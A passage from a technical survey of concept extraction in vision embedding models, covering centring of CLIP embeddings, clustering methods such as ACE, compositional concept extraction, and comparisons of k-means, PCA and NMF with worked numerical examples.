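Documents on different subjects have few words in common, so their cosine similarity is close to 0. Unrelated images can have a much higher one if all the embeddings lean the same way. Let u be a unit vector in that common direction, and let e₁ and e₂ be unit vectors at right angles to u and to each other. Two images might have the embeddings

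a₁ = 0.9u + 0.436e₁ and a₂ = 0.9u + 0.436e₂.

Both have length 1, since 0.9² + 0.436² = 1. Their cosine is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although they share only what every image in the collection has. In a large collection with many different e parts, those parts roughly cancel in the average, which is then close to 0.9u. Subtracting the average from every row, which is called centring, leaves 0.436e₁ and 0.436e₂, whose cosine is 0.

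Centring doesn't change the clusters in ordinary k-means, because subtracting the same vector from every row leaves the distances between rows unchanged. It does change the directions of the cluster averages. Spherical k-means depends on angles, which centring changes, so it can produce different clusters. Without centring, its concept vectors all have a large component along u and resemble one another.

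That resemblance also makes the least-squares coefficients sensitive to small changes. Suppose two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.81, and an embedding has cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with them. Its coefficients are 0.73 and 0.21. Raising the second cosine to 0.85 changes them to 0.62 and 0.35.

The effect is strong in CLIP. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and computed the cosine for every pair. With CLIP's vision transformer, the average was 0.47 and the minimum was 0.05, so even the least similar pair was less than 90 degrees apart. For a large set of unit vectors, the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the mean vector. The mean therefore has a length of about 0.69, and centring removes about 47% of the embeddings' total squared length. Without centring, a reconstruction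 that gave every image the same mean vector would account for that 47%.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower average for COCO, around 0.3, which falls to zero after centring. This figure and the higher one may come from different versions or layers of CLIP. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) explains the pattern geometrically. Before the embeddings are scaled to length 1, the images form an ellipsoid centred away from the origin, and the texts form another one elsewhere.

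Most of this common direction probably has nothing to do with the content of the photographs, so there is little reason to count it as a concept. Liang and colleagues found that in a ResNet, a convolutional network, with random, untrained weights, the embeddings of two images have an average cosine of 0.99, and that embeddings still lie close together when the inputs are random noise. However, the mean also contains whatever the images have in common. In a collection of only bird photographs, centring removes most of what "bird" contributes and leaves the differences between birds. A concept vector from centred data therefore describes how a group of images differs from the average of its collection, and that average depends on which images the collection contains.

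Centring matters again when a researcher names CLIP clusters by comparing them with text. In Liang and colleagues' data, the average image embedding and the average text embedding are 0.82 apart, so a fair comparison usually subtracts each group's mean first. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) tested this subtraction on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels an image by finding the closest class description. With descriptions written for each data set, accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points on a set of flower photographs and rose by 4.1 on a set of satellite images.

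### Early uses: segments and neurons

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), the first well-known use of clustering to find concepts in an image model. Earlier supervised methods could test only concepts that someone had already thought of. According to Schwalbe, ACE was the first unsupervised method to consider concepts spread over many neurons.

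ACE explains one class of an image classifier at a time. It takes 50 photographs of the class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments can capture whole objects, and the fine ones can capture textures and colours. ACE resizes each segment, fills the rest of the frame with grey and feeds it to the network. The network in the main experiments was Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier, and the embeddings came from one of its late layers. This gives about 7,250 vectors per class, which k-means sorts into 25 clusters.

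ACE then keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs, such as a cluster of pieces of the same lawn in one photograph. It rates each remaining concept by the share of the class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the network's score for the class.

The main limitation of clustering is that it assigns each photograph to a single cluster. Cutting the photographs into segments partly avoids this, because the tyres, lettering and asphalt in a photograph of a police van can go to separate clusters. However, a tyre on a grey background is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network may represent it differently from a tyre on a van.

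Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters on 30 people. Participants correctly picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts that people had labelled by hand. The clusters therefore look consistent to people, but both scores are too close to the maximum to show which set is better. Participants agreed less when describing a concept in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym.

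Some clusters revealed things about the network that its designers might not have guessed. The most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked contained a jersey. Other clusters seemed redundant. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering had split one concept.

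O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, instead used clusters to separate the meanings of a single neuron. They took the 100 images that most strongly activate a neuron in Inception-V3 and recorded all 2,048 activations in its layer for each image. To choose the number of clusters, they repeatedly merged the closest groups until the remaining groups were further apart than a chosen distance. They then used k-means to assign the images to that number of clusters. After removing outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, they averaged each remaining cluster and scaled the average to length 1. Spherical k-means computes concept vectors with the same formula, but the clustering here used ordinary distances.

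Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three images with a net-like pattern. The net cluster was too small to keep, so the method returned one vector for apples and one for sports. Removing outliers left only 52 of the neuron's top 100 images, so the two vectors describe about half of its strongest responses.

O'Mahony and colleagues report that the images in a cluster project much further along their concept vector than along the neuron's own axis. This has to be true on average, for the same reason that rescaled averages are the best centres in spherical k-means. Their human test is better evidence, though it was small. Eight people found the intruder every time in four questions on concepts from the first eight neurons.

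### Agreement with labelled concepts

In these studies, people judged whether clusters looked coherent. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead measured how well clusters match existing labels. They used clustering as a baseline in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, a study of which patches carry the most reliable evidence of a concept. They scaled and centred embeddings from several layers of CLIP, then ran ordinary k-means with 1,000 clusters for image patches and 50 for class tokens, which represent whole images.

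The clusters have no names, so the researchers matched each label, such as "umbrella", to the cluster that best predicted it on a validation set. A patch's score for a cluster is the dot product of its embedding and the cluster's centre. The method flags an image as containing an umbrella if any of its patches scores above a threshold for the matched cluster. The researchers measured success with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged images that contain the concept with the share of images containing the concept that the method flags.

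The researchers compared the centres with four other kinds of concept vector, using the same rule of taking an image's highest score. The test images came from COCO, from OpenSurfaces, which labels materials such as wood and glass, and from Pascal, which labels objects and their parts:

| Concept vector (CLIP) | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on labels | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
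| Average of labelled examples | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| K-means centre | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Linear classifier trained to recognise a k-means cluster | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The averages of unlabelled clusters scored within 0.02 of the averages of labelled examples on all three data sets. A classifier trained on labels was clearly better on COCO, by 0.09. The sparse autoencoder's low scores are weak evidence against that method. Goldberg and colleagues had only one pretrained autoencoder, for a single late layer of CLIP, while the other methods could use whichever of six layers worked best for each concept.

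This freedom also makes k-means look better. With 1,000 clusters at each of six layers, there were 6,000 candidates for each of the 29 COCO labels. The result shows that most labels have a cluster that follows them fairly well, but a person browsing the clusters without labels might not find it. The many clusters that match no label don't affect the score.

Clustering whole images worked less well. With only class tokens, the k-means centres scored 0.58 on COCO, 0.44 on OpenSurfaces and 0.65 on Pascal, while averages of labelled images scored 0.68, 0.49 and 0.72. The gap is several times wider than for patches. One likely reason is that a COCO photograph usually contains several objects, but clustering assigns it to only one group. Another is that there were fewer clusters, and 50 clusters at any one layer cannot provide a separate one for each of the 83 labelled Pascal concepts in this study.

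A benchmark that scores every concept, with or without a matching label, gives less favourable results. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) evaluates concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first score an image on a set of concepts and then predict its class from those scores alone. It tests five that find their concepts without labels. One of these, D-CBM, clusters image segments to find its concepts, and three others use sparse autoencoders.

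To test whether a concept has a single meaning, Alshami and colleagues took the 15 images that scored highest for it, used DINOv2 to embed the regions responsible for those scores, and tried to split them into two to six clusters. They counted the concept as having several visual meanings if any split separated the regions cleanly. D-CBM and the other model without a sparse autoencoder had a larger share of such concepts, especially under moderate and strict definitions of a clean split. In PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, two data sets with small labelled parts, the regions behind each D-CBM concept also resembled one another only weakly across images. Two of the three autoencoder models, which learn concepts at several levels of detail, did better on both measures.

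These results are consistent with the good F1 scores, because a collection of clusters can contain a good match for most labels along with many muddled clusters. But they don't isolate the effect of clustering, because the five classifiers also differ in how they were trained and in which CLIP features they use. Alshami and colleagues call the choice of features a critical factor.

### Choosing the number of clusters

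Researchers can't choose the number of clusters, k, by minimizing reconstruction error alone, because the smallest achievable error keeps falling as k grows, until every item has its own cluster. Goldberg and colleagues used an elbow curve, which plots a quality measure against k to show where adding clusters stops helping much. Ghorbani and colleagues chose 25 clusters after trying several clustering methods, one of which typically returned 30 to 70 per class. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 by default and lets the user change the number.

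Using more clusters does not necessarily reveal more concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) applied k-means to the activations of single neurons and then looked for a description of each cluster. It used five clusters because larger numbers mostly repeated the same descriptions, with lower average scores.

Setting a distance threshold instead of k still requires a choice that affects the number of concepts found. O'Mahony and colleagues examined a neuron that responds to underwater photographs. A small threshold gives two concepts, scuba divers and general underwater scenes, while a larger one gives a single concept. The researchers take this as a hint that concepts may vary continuously instead of forming separate units. If so, neither result is wrong, and the threshold sets the level of detail.

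A study of a robot model shows how much the count can depend on how the data are prepared. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) examined GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They preferred clusters to sparse autoencoders because autoencoders need large amounts of training data, which makes them slow to adapt in a fast-moving field such as robotics. They do not report training an autoencoder on their own data set of 24,000 samples from 24 tabletop tasks, so their preference is not based on a comparison of results.

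Wulff and colleagues tried k-means but chose a method that merges the closest groups up to a distance threshold, because it did better in early trials. They tuned the threshold separately for each layer and compared four ways of preparing the embeddings. One option was to reduce each embedding to 100 numbers with principal component analysis. Another was to cluster the model's image-and-text embeddings, weighted by how much attention the part that generates movements pays to them, in place of that part's own embeddings, which start out as mostly noise. The average number of clusters was:

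| Preparation | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| None | 15,704 |
| Attention weighting | 3,835 |
| Reduction to 100 numbers | 26 |
| Both | 7 |

With no preparation, most clusters were tiny, and many contained only one sample. Using both steps separated the clusters most sharply, but the silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

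Naming the clusters didn't help to choose among these options. For each of the largest clusters, a vision-language model described the five samples closest to the centre and then condensed the descriptions into one label. The labels were mostly variations on picking up an object and putting it in a container. Their average CLIP similarity to the video frames was between 0.21 and 0.23 in every setting. Wulff and colleagues attribute this partly to how alike the videos look. A label shared by several clusters also does little to explain why the model separates them.

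### One cluster per item

Smaller pieces reduce the problem of mixed content but do not remove it. A patch from a red striped awning contains the concepts "red", "striped" and "awning", but k-means assigns it to only one cluster.

Goldberg and colleagues avoid the restriction when they score images by computing the dot product of each patch with every centre and ignoring the cluster assignments. In the original algorithm's notation, they use ACᵀ without (CCᵀ)⁻¹, the correction for overlap between concept vectors. Omitting the correction makes a large difference for the four beach and dog photographs. Scaled to length 1, the "beach" and "dog" centres have a cosine of 0.6. The photograph of a beach with a distant dog has cosines of 0.95 with "beach" and 0.82 with "dog", which makes it look almost as much a dog picture as a beach picture. With the correction, the least-squares coefficients are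 0.71 and 0.40.

Ghorbani, O'Mahony, Goldberg, Wulff and their colleagues all keep the cluster centres, or the clusters themselves, but omit the least-squares fit because they don't need to rebuild embeddings to rank concepts, detect them or describe groups of images. Their studies therefore show that cluster averages can correspond to recognisable things, but not how well a sum of these averages represents an image.

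Adding the second step would also take care if the embeddings are centred before each cluster is averaged, because the averages, weighted by cluster size, then add up to zero. One of them is therefore a weighted sum of the others, and CCᵀ has no inverse. The four photographs have a mean of (3, 3), and after centring the two cluster averages are (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). The "beach" vector is now the negative of the "dog" vector, so no fit can recover separate amounts of each. Dropping one centre, or using a version of the formula that tolerates such overlap, gets around the missing inverse but does not restore the distinction between the two concepts.

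A cluster average also describes a typical member of a group, which may not be a good building block. If most of the dogs in a collection are on grass, the average of the dog cluster contains grass. Representing a dog on a sofa then requires subtracting the grass, the same kind of negative correction needed for the document that contained only "wing".

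## Finding concept vectors that can be added together

Clustering gives each image only one concept. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) looked for concept vectors that can be combined by addition. If one vector stands for "white bird" and another for "small bird", the images closest to their sum should show small white birds.

They illustrate the test with CLIP embeddings of CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs. They found the concept vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. The top images for "white bird" showed white birds and those for "small bird" showed small ones, but the top images for the sum of the two vectors did not show small white birds.

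### Why sums of principal components fail

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose centred embeddings have only two coordinates, one for colour and one for size:

| Bird | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Small white | 1 | 1 |
| Large white | 1 | −1 |
| Small black | −1 | 1 |
| Large black | −1 | −1 |

If most white birds in the collection are large and most black ones are small, the embeddings vary most along the diagonal from small black to large white. PCA returns that diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), and the direction perpendicular to it, (0.71, 0.71). The top images for the first vector are large white birds, so someone might name it "white". The top images for the second are small white birds, so they might name it "small". Adding "white" and "small" gives (1.41, 0), which is equally close to white birds of both sizes.

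The researchers' blog post, DebugML's *compositional concepts*, gives a different reason: PCA forces all concept vectors to be perpendicular. This constraint prevents PCA from giving black, brown and white a vector each, as the next section explains. But it can't account for why "white" plus "small" fails, because the researchers argue that those two vectors should be perpendicular.

### Which concepts should be at right angles

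Stein and colleagues group concepts into attributes. An attribute, such as colour, is a set of concepts that exclude one another. Writing R(c) for the vector of concept c, they call concept vectors compositional if

R(cᵢ ∪ cⱼ) = wᵢR(cᵢ) + wⱼR(cⱼ)

for some positive weights wᵢ and wⱼ, where cᵢ ∪ cⱼ is the combination of the two concepts. An image's embedding should likewise be a positive sum of the concepts it shows, one from each attribute. This is stricter than Dhillon and Modha's least-squares fit, which uses every concept vector for every item and allows negative coefficients.

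To find out what such vectors look like, Stein and colleagues used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple solids. They took images of single objects in three colours and three shapes, centred the CLIP embeddings, and averaged them for each colour and each shape. They report cosines from −0.52 to −0.49 between colours, from −0.68 to −0.13 between shapes, and from −0.15 to 0.19 between a colour and a shape. They conclude that concepts from different attributes should be roughly perpendicular, while concepts from the same attribute need not be.

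The negative cosines within an attribute mostly result from centring, which makes the weighted colour averages add up to zero, as it does with cluster averages. Three vectors of equal length that add up to zero have pairwise cosines of −0.5. They also lie in a plane, which can contain only two perpendicular vectors, so PCA cannot give each of the three its own component.

Stein and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the right angles between attributes. It assumes that the vector for each combination, such as "red cube", is drawn independently at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The centred averages for a colour and a shape are then almost certainly close to perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

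This assumption weakens the argument considerably. If the vectors are independent, "red cube" has no more in common with "red sphere" than with "blue cylinder". A model with such embeddings would have no shared representation of red, yet the averages would still be perpendicular. Near-right angles are therefore poor evidence that a model composes concepts.

The researchers add that each combination can then be approximately rebuilt from the sum of its colour and shape averages, but the accuracy depends on the size of the grid. With three colours and three shapes, nine centred random vectors vary in eight independent directions. The colour averages account for two of these and the shape averages for two more, so the sums recover about half of the variation. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, they would recover less than 10%. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), an earlier study of additive structure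 in CLIP's text embeddings, states that "generic" embeddings cannot be decomposed in this way.

### The algorithm

Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE) builds the right angles in. It searches for one attribute at a time, each in its own subspace, and uses spherical k-means within that subspace. The user chooses the number of attributes M, the number of concepts per attribute K and the dimension S of each subspace. With the embeddings in the rows of A, each round goes as follows:

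1. Start from a d-by-S matrix P whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and from K provisional concept vectors.
2. Hold the clusters fixed and adjust P slightly so that the projected embeddings AP separate more cleanly into those clusters.
3. Hold P fixed and run spherical k-means on AP to update the K concept vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, then store the concept vectors.
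5. Replace A with A − APPᵀ, which deletes everything in the subspace, and start the next round.

Step 2 uses gradient ascent on the silhouette score, the same measure of separation that Wulff and colleagues used for their robot data. Maximizing that score alone can produce clusters that are well separated in the subspace but don't correspond to clusters in the original space. CCE therefore adds a term that increases with the cosine between each cluster's centre, mapped back to the original space, and the average of that cluster's full embeddings. Without this term, the average cosine between CCE's vectors and the labelled CLEVR averages fell from 0.99 to 0.78.

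Suppose the first round finds colour in the first two of three coordinates. Step 5 then turns an embedding of (0.9, −0.2, 0.5) into (0, 0, 0.5). The colour coordinates are then zero in all later rounds, so any concept vector found in those rounds is perpendicular to every colour vector. The colour vectors can be at any angle to one another.

An image still belongs to only one cluster per round, but after M rounds it has M memberships, such as one for colour and one for size. This removes much of the one-cluster limitation of ordinary k-means. However, if the model's directions for colour and size overlap, removing the colour subspace also removes some of the information about size.

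Perpendicular vectors don't guarantee that the addition test succeeds, either. Stein and colleagues offer a proof that they do if each vector ranks every image with its concept above every image without it, but the last step holds only when the comparison image lacks both concepts. Suppose a small white bird has a cosine of 0.3 with "white" and 0.3 with "small", and a large, bright white bird has cosines of 0.8 and −0.1. Each vector can still rank the images perfectly for its own concept, but the large bird has the higher total, 0.7 against 0.6, so it ranks above the small one for "small white bird".

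### Results with labelled attributes

The controlled experiments used 1,001 CLEVR images, 261 CUB photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, and 1,125 factual statements, each true or false and about one of three topics. CLIP embedded the images, and the language model Llama-2 13B Chat embedded the text. The baselines included PCA, k-means, dictionary learning, random vectors, semi-NMF (a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the dictionary) and the Concept Transformer, which learns concepts while training a classifier.

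The main measure is the compositionality score. For n embeddings a, each with a set C(a) of labelled concepts, it is

(1/n) Σₐ min ‖a − Σ λ_c R(c)‖,

where the inner sum runs over the concepts c in C(a) and the minimum is over coefficients λ_c ≥ 0. This is the average distance between an embedding and the best positive sum of the concepts it is labelled with, so lower is better. The researchers also measured the cosine between each learned vector and the average of the images with the matching label. Finally, they trained a linear model to detect combinations such as "small white" from an image's cosines with the separate concepts, and measured its mean average precision, which is at most 1. The bird photographs gave these results:

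| Concept vectors | Compositionality score | Cosine with labelled average | Precision on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | 0.462 | 1 | 0.808 |
| CCE | 0.459 | 0.770 | 0.648 |
| PCA | 0.472 | 0.503 | 0.663 |
| K-means | 0.496 | 0.719 | 0.651 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.498 | 0.661 | 0.650 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.495 | 0.696 | 0.629 |
| Concept Transformer | 0.545 | 0.066 | 0.510 |
| Random | 0.545 | 0.043 | 0.445 |

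CCE has the best score and matches the labels most closely, but PCA is slightly better at detecting combinations, even though the same kind of data was used to show PCA's failure. This may be because the linear model can learn unequal or negative weights that undo some of PCA's mixing, while the addition test uses a plain sum.

Two concepts explain only a small part of a bird photograph's embedding. Random vectors explain almost nothing, and even the labelled averages reduce the random vectors' distance of 0.545 by only about 15%. The rest of the embedding presumably reflects species, pose and background. CCE scores lower than the labelled averages, which suggests that the score depends on how closely the vectors fit the embeddings as well as how faithfully they match the labels.

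On CLEVR, CCE recovered the attributes almost perfectly. Its score was 3.163, compared with 3.162 for the labelled averages and 3.367 for the best baseline. Its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the labelled averages. Results were similar with embeddings from two other image models. But CLEVR is an easy case because its plain objects differ in little besides colour and shape.

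All these measures depend on known attributes, because someone has to match each label to a learned vector. The researchers probably also used those attributes to choose the number of concepts. For CLEVR, K was 3, the true number of colours and of shapes. For the factual statements, the numbers of concepts in the three rounds were four, two and three, and the labels distinguish two truth values and three topics. The match between learned and labelled vectors also depends on how balanced the data is. When the researchers removed some of the red objects from CLEVR, CCE's "red" vector moved away from the labelled one.

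### Results without labelled attributes

The larger collections had no attribute labels to match, so Stein and colleagues named each concept by looking at its top images, then inspected the top images for sums of concepts. In CUB, "white birds" plus "birds in hands" gave white birds in hands, although CUB has no label for hands. These are selected examples, and they do not report how often sums succeed. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to name some concepts and their sums. In three of the four CUB examples, its name for the sum left out one of the parts. For instance, "wrens" plus "birds with food in their beaks" became "wrens".

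To compare the methods numerically, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each item's cosines with the concept vectors. With 100 concepts, CCE reached 76.5% accuracy on CUB's bird species, compared with 75.8% for semi-NMF and 72.7% for PCA. On HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions, it reached 80.05%, compared with 79.65% for dictionary learning. It also led narrowly on a larger set of factual statements. On newsgroup posts it reached 61.7%, behind semi-NMF at 62.2% and PCA at 62.0%. CCE did poorly with few concepts.

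On CUB and HAM10000, CCE also beat a classifier trained directly on the embeddings. The cosines are weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates after the embedding is scaled to length 1, so they add no information. The gain must come from making the classifier easier to train or less prone to overfitting.

These gains are small for the amount of computation CCE needs. It took about two hours on the 18,846 newsgroup posts, while k-means took 26 seconds and PCA took 3 seconds.

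No other group appears to have published a replication. The most direct reply is by Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability*. They adopt the definition of compositional concepts but object that CCE needs many images that share a concept. Their method uses an image generator to extract objects and attributes from a single image. They start from the link Stein and colleagues drew between right angles and composition, and do not test it independently.

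### Does the model itself compose concepts?

A good compositionality score shows that sums of the chosen vectors fit images whose attributes are known. To learn whether the model represents "red" in the same way across objects, researchers need to test combinations that were not used to find the vectors.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) estimates concept vectors from labelled images. The paper proves that if embeddings are exact sums of sufficiently independent concept vectors, examples of each concept value in two combinations are enough to classify all the other combinations. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. With vectors estimated from such samples, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every data set, but no model was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colour,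 and DINOv2 did best on properties such as shape and orientation.

A later theorem gives a better reason to expect right angles than the one about random vectors. The theorem, from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), concerns linear classifiers trained on different subsets of the combinations. Suppose these classifiers all label every combination correctly and assign the same probabilities as each other. If each concept has two values, the embeddings must then be sums of one vector per concept, and the difference between the vectors for "red" and "blue" must be perpendicular to the difference between those for "cube" and "sphere".

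Real models meet these conditions only in part. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variance relevant to the labelled concepts, compared with 12% to 42% for an untrained network. Models in which sums explained more of this variance also classified unseen combinations more accurately. Some of the additive structure therefore comes from training, not just from averaging. But plain addition may not be the best way to describe it. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) classified combinations more accurately with a decomposition that follows the curved surface on which CLIP's unit-length embeddings lie.

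If the embedding of a scene with several objects is only the sum of its colour and shape vectors, it cannot record which colour belongs to which shape, because red + cube + blue + sphere is the same sum as blue + cube + red + sphere. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP embeddings of two-object scenes are close to sums of whole-object vectors, such as one for "red cube". In one set of synthetic scenes, these sums explained 84% of the variance, compared with 53% for an untrained network.

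However, CLIP has no simple rule for building the "red cube" vector from "red" and "cube". The mapping differs between combinations, so it does not extend to new objects. The researchers think this is why CLIP often fails to match such scenes with the right captions. They also trained small models from scratch, and those that handled new combinations joined colour and shape by multiplicative interactions, not by addition alone.

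## Clustering, principal components and NMF on the same image activations

Fel and colleagues made methods for extracting concept vectors comparable by writing four of them as one problem. Each looks for the dictionary C and the coefficients Z that minimise the reconstruction error ‖A − ZC‖², subject to a constraint:

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere |
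| PCA | The concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another (CCᵀ = I) |
| NMF | No entry of Z or C is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes Z from A, with a limit on the number of non-zero coefficients |

Dhillon and Modha's concept decomposition fits this scheme only in part, because its dictionary comes from clustering but its coefficients are as unconstrained as those of PCA. It also solves for C and Z one after the other instead of minimising the error over both together.

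### What a concept vector means under each constraint

The four beach and dog photographs, with embeddings (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5), show how much the constraint matters. With two concept vectors, the methods give:

| Method | Concept vectors | Coefficients of the empty beach | Coefficients of the beach with a distant dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
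| PCA, after subtracting the mean (3, 3) | (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 3.54 and −0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| NMF | (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Concept decomposition, after scaling to length 1 | (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95) | 1.19 and −0.40 | 0.71 and 0.40 |

In k-means, each concept vector is the average activation of a group of similar images and represents a typical member of that group. An image's coefficients show only which group it belongs to.

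A PCA concept vector is a direction of variation. The first one here accounts for 93% of the variance and runs from the studio dog at one end to the empty beach at the other, so a single concept vector covers both subjects. PCA can also miss what all the images share. Fel and colleagues give the example of a class of dog photographs that all show a dog's head. The head doesn't vary, so PCA may give it little weight.

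Requiring these vectors to be at right angles is not enough to determine them, since rotating them within their subspace leaves the error unchanged. PCA takes the directions in order of variance, but a person might choose different directions or a different order.

An NMF concept vector is an additive part. An image can contain more or less of it but never a negative amount, and one part can't cancel another. In the example, NMF picks out the two pure photographs. Non-negative sums of two vectors only reach the wedge between them, so a perfect fit needs a wedge that includes both (5, 0) and (0, 5). C can't have negative entries, so the wedge can't be any wider. The cluster averages used in concept decomposition lie inside this wedge, so the empty beach needs −0.40 of "dog".

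This result depends on the pure photographs. If the collection had only the two mixed ones, the concept vectors could be those two, (5, 0) and (0, 5), or many pairs in between.

NMF vectors also need not look like parts. In *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means — Spectral Clustering*, Ding, He and colleagues (2005) ran NMF on the pixels of face photographs and digit images. Many of the vectors resembled whole faces or whole digits, much as cluster centres would. The non-negativity constraint allows a parts-based representation but does not guarantee it, though Fel and colleagues write that NMF "inherently fosters" one.

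### Computing NMF

NMF has no direct formula like the one for least-squares coefficients. A standard procedure, which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung popularised, starts from positive numbers and alternates two updates. The first adjusts each coefficient, and the second adjusts each entry of the dictionary:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ · (ACᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (ZCCᵀ)ᵢⱼ

cⱼₗ ← cⱼₗ · (ZᵀA)ⱼₗ / (ZᵀZC)ⱼₗ

In the first update, the numerator is the dot product of the concept vector with the actual embedding, and the denominator is its dot product with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too much of the concept, the ratio is below 1 and the coefficient shrinks.

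Suppose the dictionary holds the k-means centres, and the empty beach starts with coefficients 1.2 and 0.2. The reconstruction is (5.7, 2.7), which is too long and contains too much "dog". The numerators are 22.5 and 7.5 and the denominators are 29.7 and 20.7, so the coefficients become 0.91 and 0.07. The squared error falls from 7.78 to 3.50. The second update then adjusts the concept vectors.

Each update multiplies the current values by positive ratios, so positive values never become negative, as the constraint requires, and a coefficient of exactly 0 stays at 0. The starting values should therefore all be positive. Neither update raises the error, but the result depends on the starting point, as with k-means. To describe a new image, a researcher keeps the dictionary fixed and repeats only the first update.

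### The condition that turns NMF into clustering

On non-negative data, every k-means solution also satisfies the constraints of NMF, because the average of non-negative vectors is non-negative. The best NMF error is therefore never higher than the best k-means error with the same k.

Adding an orthogonality condition turns NMF into a form of clustering, but only if the condition applies to the coefficients. Fel and colleagues apply it to the dictionary, V, and cite *On the equivalence of nonnegative matrix factorization and spectral clustering* (2005), by Ding, He and Simon. The longer version of that paper, by Ding and colleagues, proves the result when the columns of the coefficient matrix, Z, are orthogonal.

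The dot product of two columns of Z is a sum of non-negative terms, one per image, so it is zero only if every term is zero. In that case, no image has non-zero coefficients for both concepts. If this holds for every pair of columns, each image uses at most one concept vector, as in clustering.

Requiring the dictionary to be perpendicular instead divides the neurons into groups and leaves the images free to mix concepts, because non-negative concept vectors at right angles can't have non-zero entries in the same coordinate. The NMF vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) are at right angles, yet the photograph with the distant dog contains 0.8 of one and 0.6 of the other. Fel and colleagues' version is probably a notation error, since some papers use V for the coefficients.

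Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering*, show that even perpendicular coefficients do not give exactly k-means. Each image uses one concept vector but can have its own multiple of it, whereas k-means also requires the non-zero coefficients within a cluster to be equal. Without that requirement, the method maximises

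Σ ‖a‖² cos²(a, c)

where the sum runs over all embeddings a, and c is the concept vector of the cluster that a belongs to. For embeddings of length 1, this is the variant of spherical k-means that allows scaled copies of the concept vectors. For embeddings of unequal length, the longer ones count more. Pompili and colleagues consider this an advantage when longer vectors are more reliable, as word counts from longer documents usually are.

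### Embeddings with negative numbers

CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings contain negative numbers, which NMF cannot reproduce because it only adds non-negative parts. Centring also introduces negative numbers into the outputs of layers that end in ReLU. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) describes two variants of NMF that allow negative numbers in the data.

Semi-NMF, one of Stein and colleagues' baselines, keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the concept vectors have entries of either sign. It can be seen as k-means with a looser rule for Z, in which an image may belong to several clusters by different amounts. The algorithm starts from a k-means solution and adds 0.2 to every coefficient, so that none is stuck at 0. It then alternates between computing the best dictionary for the current coefficients,

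C = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA,

and a multiplicative update of the coefficients that handles positive and negative terms separately. The formula for C is the mirror image of the least-squares step in concept decomposition, which fixes C and solves for Z.

Semi-NMF is harder to interpret than NMF because its concept vectors can have negative entries, which lets them cancel each other even when all the coefficients are positive. The vectors are also less constrained. For the four photographs, (6, −1) and (−1, 6) give a perfect fit with non-negative coefficients, but the empty beach contains 0.86 of the first vector and 0.14 of the second.

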